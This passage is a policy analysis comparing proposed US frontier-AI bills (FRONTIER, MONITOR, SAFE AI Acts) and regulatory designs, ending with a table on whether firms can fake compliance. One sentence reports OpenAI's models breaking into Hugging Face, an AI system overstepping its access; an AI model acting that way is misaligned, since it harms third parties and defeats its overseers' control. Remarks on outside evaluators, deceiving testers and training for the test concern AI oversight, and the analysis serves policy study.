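The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three tiers in the July text. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a public safety framework and a yearly audit. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending would have to hire a licensed verifier to assess their risks continuously. These tiers spare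 entrants the most expensive duty. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million in California.

The bill sets no binding federal safety standards, and its weak point is the test verifiers would apply. Under the July text, a verifier would judge whether a developer had reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model would pass if it brought benefits of $100 billion and had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $10 billion. Spending another $100 million might cut that chance to 0.1% and prevent $9 billion of expected harm, but the developer wouldn't have to spend it. A start-up's model with the same risk but only $5 billion of benefits would fail, although a model with fewer users may also be less dangerous. Applied literally,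 the test is easiest for popular models to pass, and those mostly belong to incumbents.

Supporters of licensed verifiers see the lack of fixed standards as a strength. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers verifiers to technical standards written into law, which could soon be out of date. A coalition of advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), instead asked the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. Both concerns are valid, but binding standards don't have to be fixed in statute, because a regulator can update them without a new law.

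Whether developers could fake compliance under the July text depends on rules that haven't been written yet. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the text leaves the rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest and funding to a new official, whose post it creates in a single line of definitions. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that those rules could determine whether verification works.

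**The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a developer can release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising the Trump administration's current practice. Independent verifiers would test the models. Careful developers would benefit from their safety spending, but only up to the level the standard requires. Of the three bills, it poses the clearest risk to entrants, unless it limits how long a review can take and helps small developers pay for it.

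Schiff's earlier comments explain part of the purpose. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued for requiring them at all of these companies. The requirement would help companies such as Anthropic that accepted outside evaluators voluntarily.

**The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Beyer said in November that they were still seeking comments on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any use, including internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their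 models take against third parties. If such a law had applied when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI would probably have had to pay for the damage.

This combination does the most to reward care. The standards penalise developers that fall below the minimum, and liability gives the others a reason to exceed it. Embedded evaluators are also hard to deceive because they can see how a developer behaves between tests. But they may become too friendly with the developer's staff, a risk the US nuclear regulator addresses by limiting how long its resident inspectors stay at one power plant. If taxpayers cover the evaluators' salaries, entrants avoid much of the fixed cost. Khan thinks government assessment could be faster and more independent than private assessment while there are only about five frontier laboratories.

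Liability would still have little effect on a careless start-up with few assets, so the case for adding compulsory insurance is strong. The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. This could make the race safer, but a uniform limit would preserve the leaders' advantage.

Hashim and colleagues consider timing the bill's biggest problem. The government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, a careful developer would have to compete without their help against careless developers, who could each release several models in that time. Some outside checks may begin sooner, because a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

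### The designs compared

The table below applies the three questions to each design. "Data" means evidence from other industries, since nobody has yet measured these effects for frontier AI. "Model" includes cost projections and worked examples, and "argument" means reasoning alone.

| Design | Does a careful firm gain? | How much cost is fixed? | Can a firm fake compliance? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
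| Pre-market approval | Yes, but only up to the pass mark (argument) | Most of it, and delay adds more (data) | Less easily if the regulator runs the tests (argument) |
| Required documents | Hardly (model) | Most of it, though the total is small for a frontier developer (model) | Yes (model) |
| Standards that set a result | Yes, if tests capture the danger (model) | Most of the testing cost (argument) | Yes, by training for the test (argument) |
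| Liability | Yes, among firms that can pay (data) | Little (argument) | Less easily, if harm is traceable and fault is irrelevant (model) |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes, if premiums track risk (model) | Less than with a flat fee, if premiums track risk (model) | Sometimes, since insurers vary in how well they check (data) |
| Tax credits | Yes for credits on all spending, less for credits on increases (model) | None (argument) | Yes, by relabelling other work (data) |
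| Procurement preferences | Yes, among firms that want government customers (argument) | Most of it, but only for bidders (argument) | Yes, if buyers check only documents (model) |
| Legal protection after private verification | Less than a careless firm that also passes (model) | Most of it, as with financial audits (data) | Yes, if firms choose and pay their verifiers (data) |
| Industry body with statutory powers | Possibly, if members protect a shared reputation (argument) | Depends on how the body sets its fees (argument) | Less easily, because members know the technology (argument) |
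| Publicly funded evaluations | Only if the results have consequences (argument) | Little for the developer (argument) | Less easily, because the developer doesn't choose the tester (data) |
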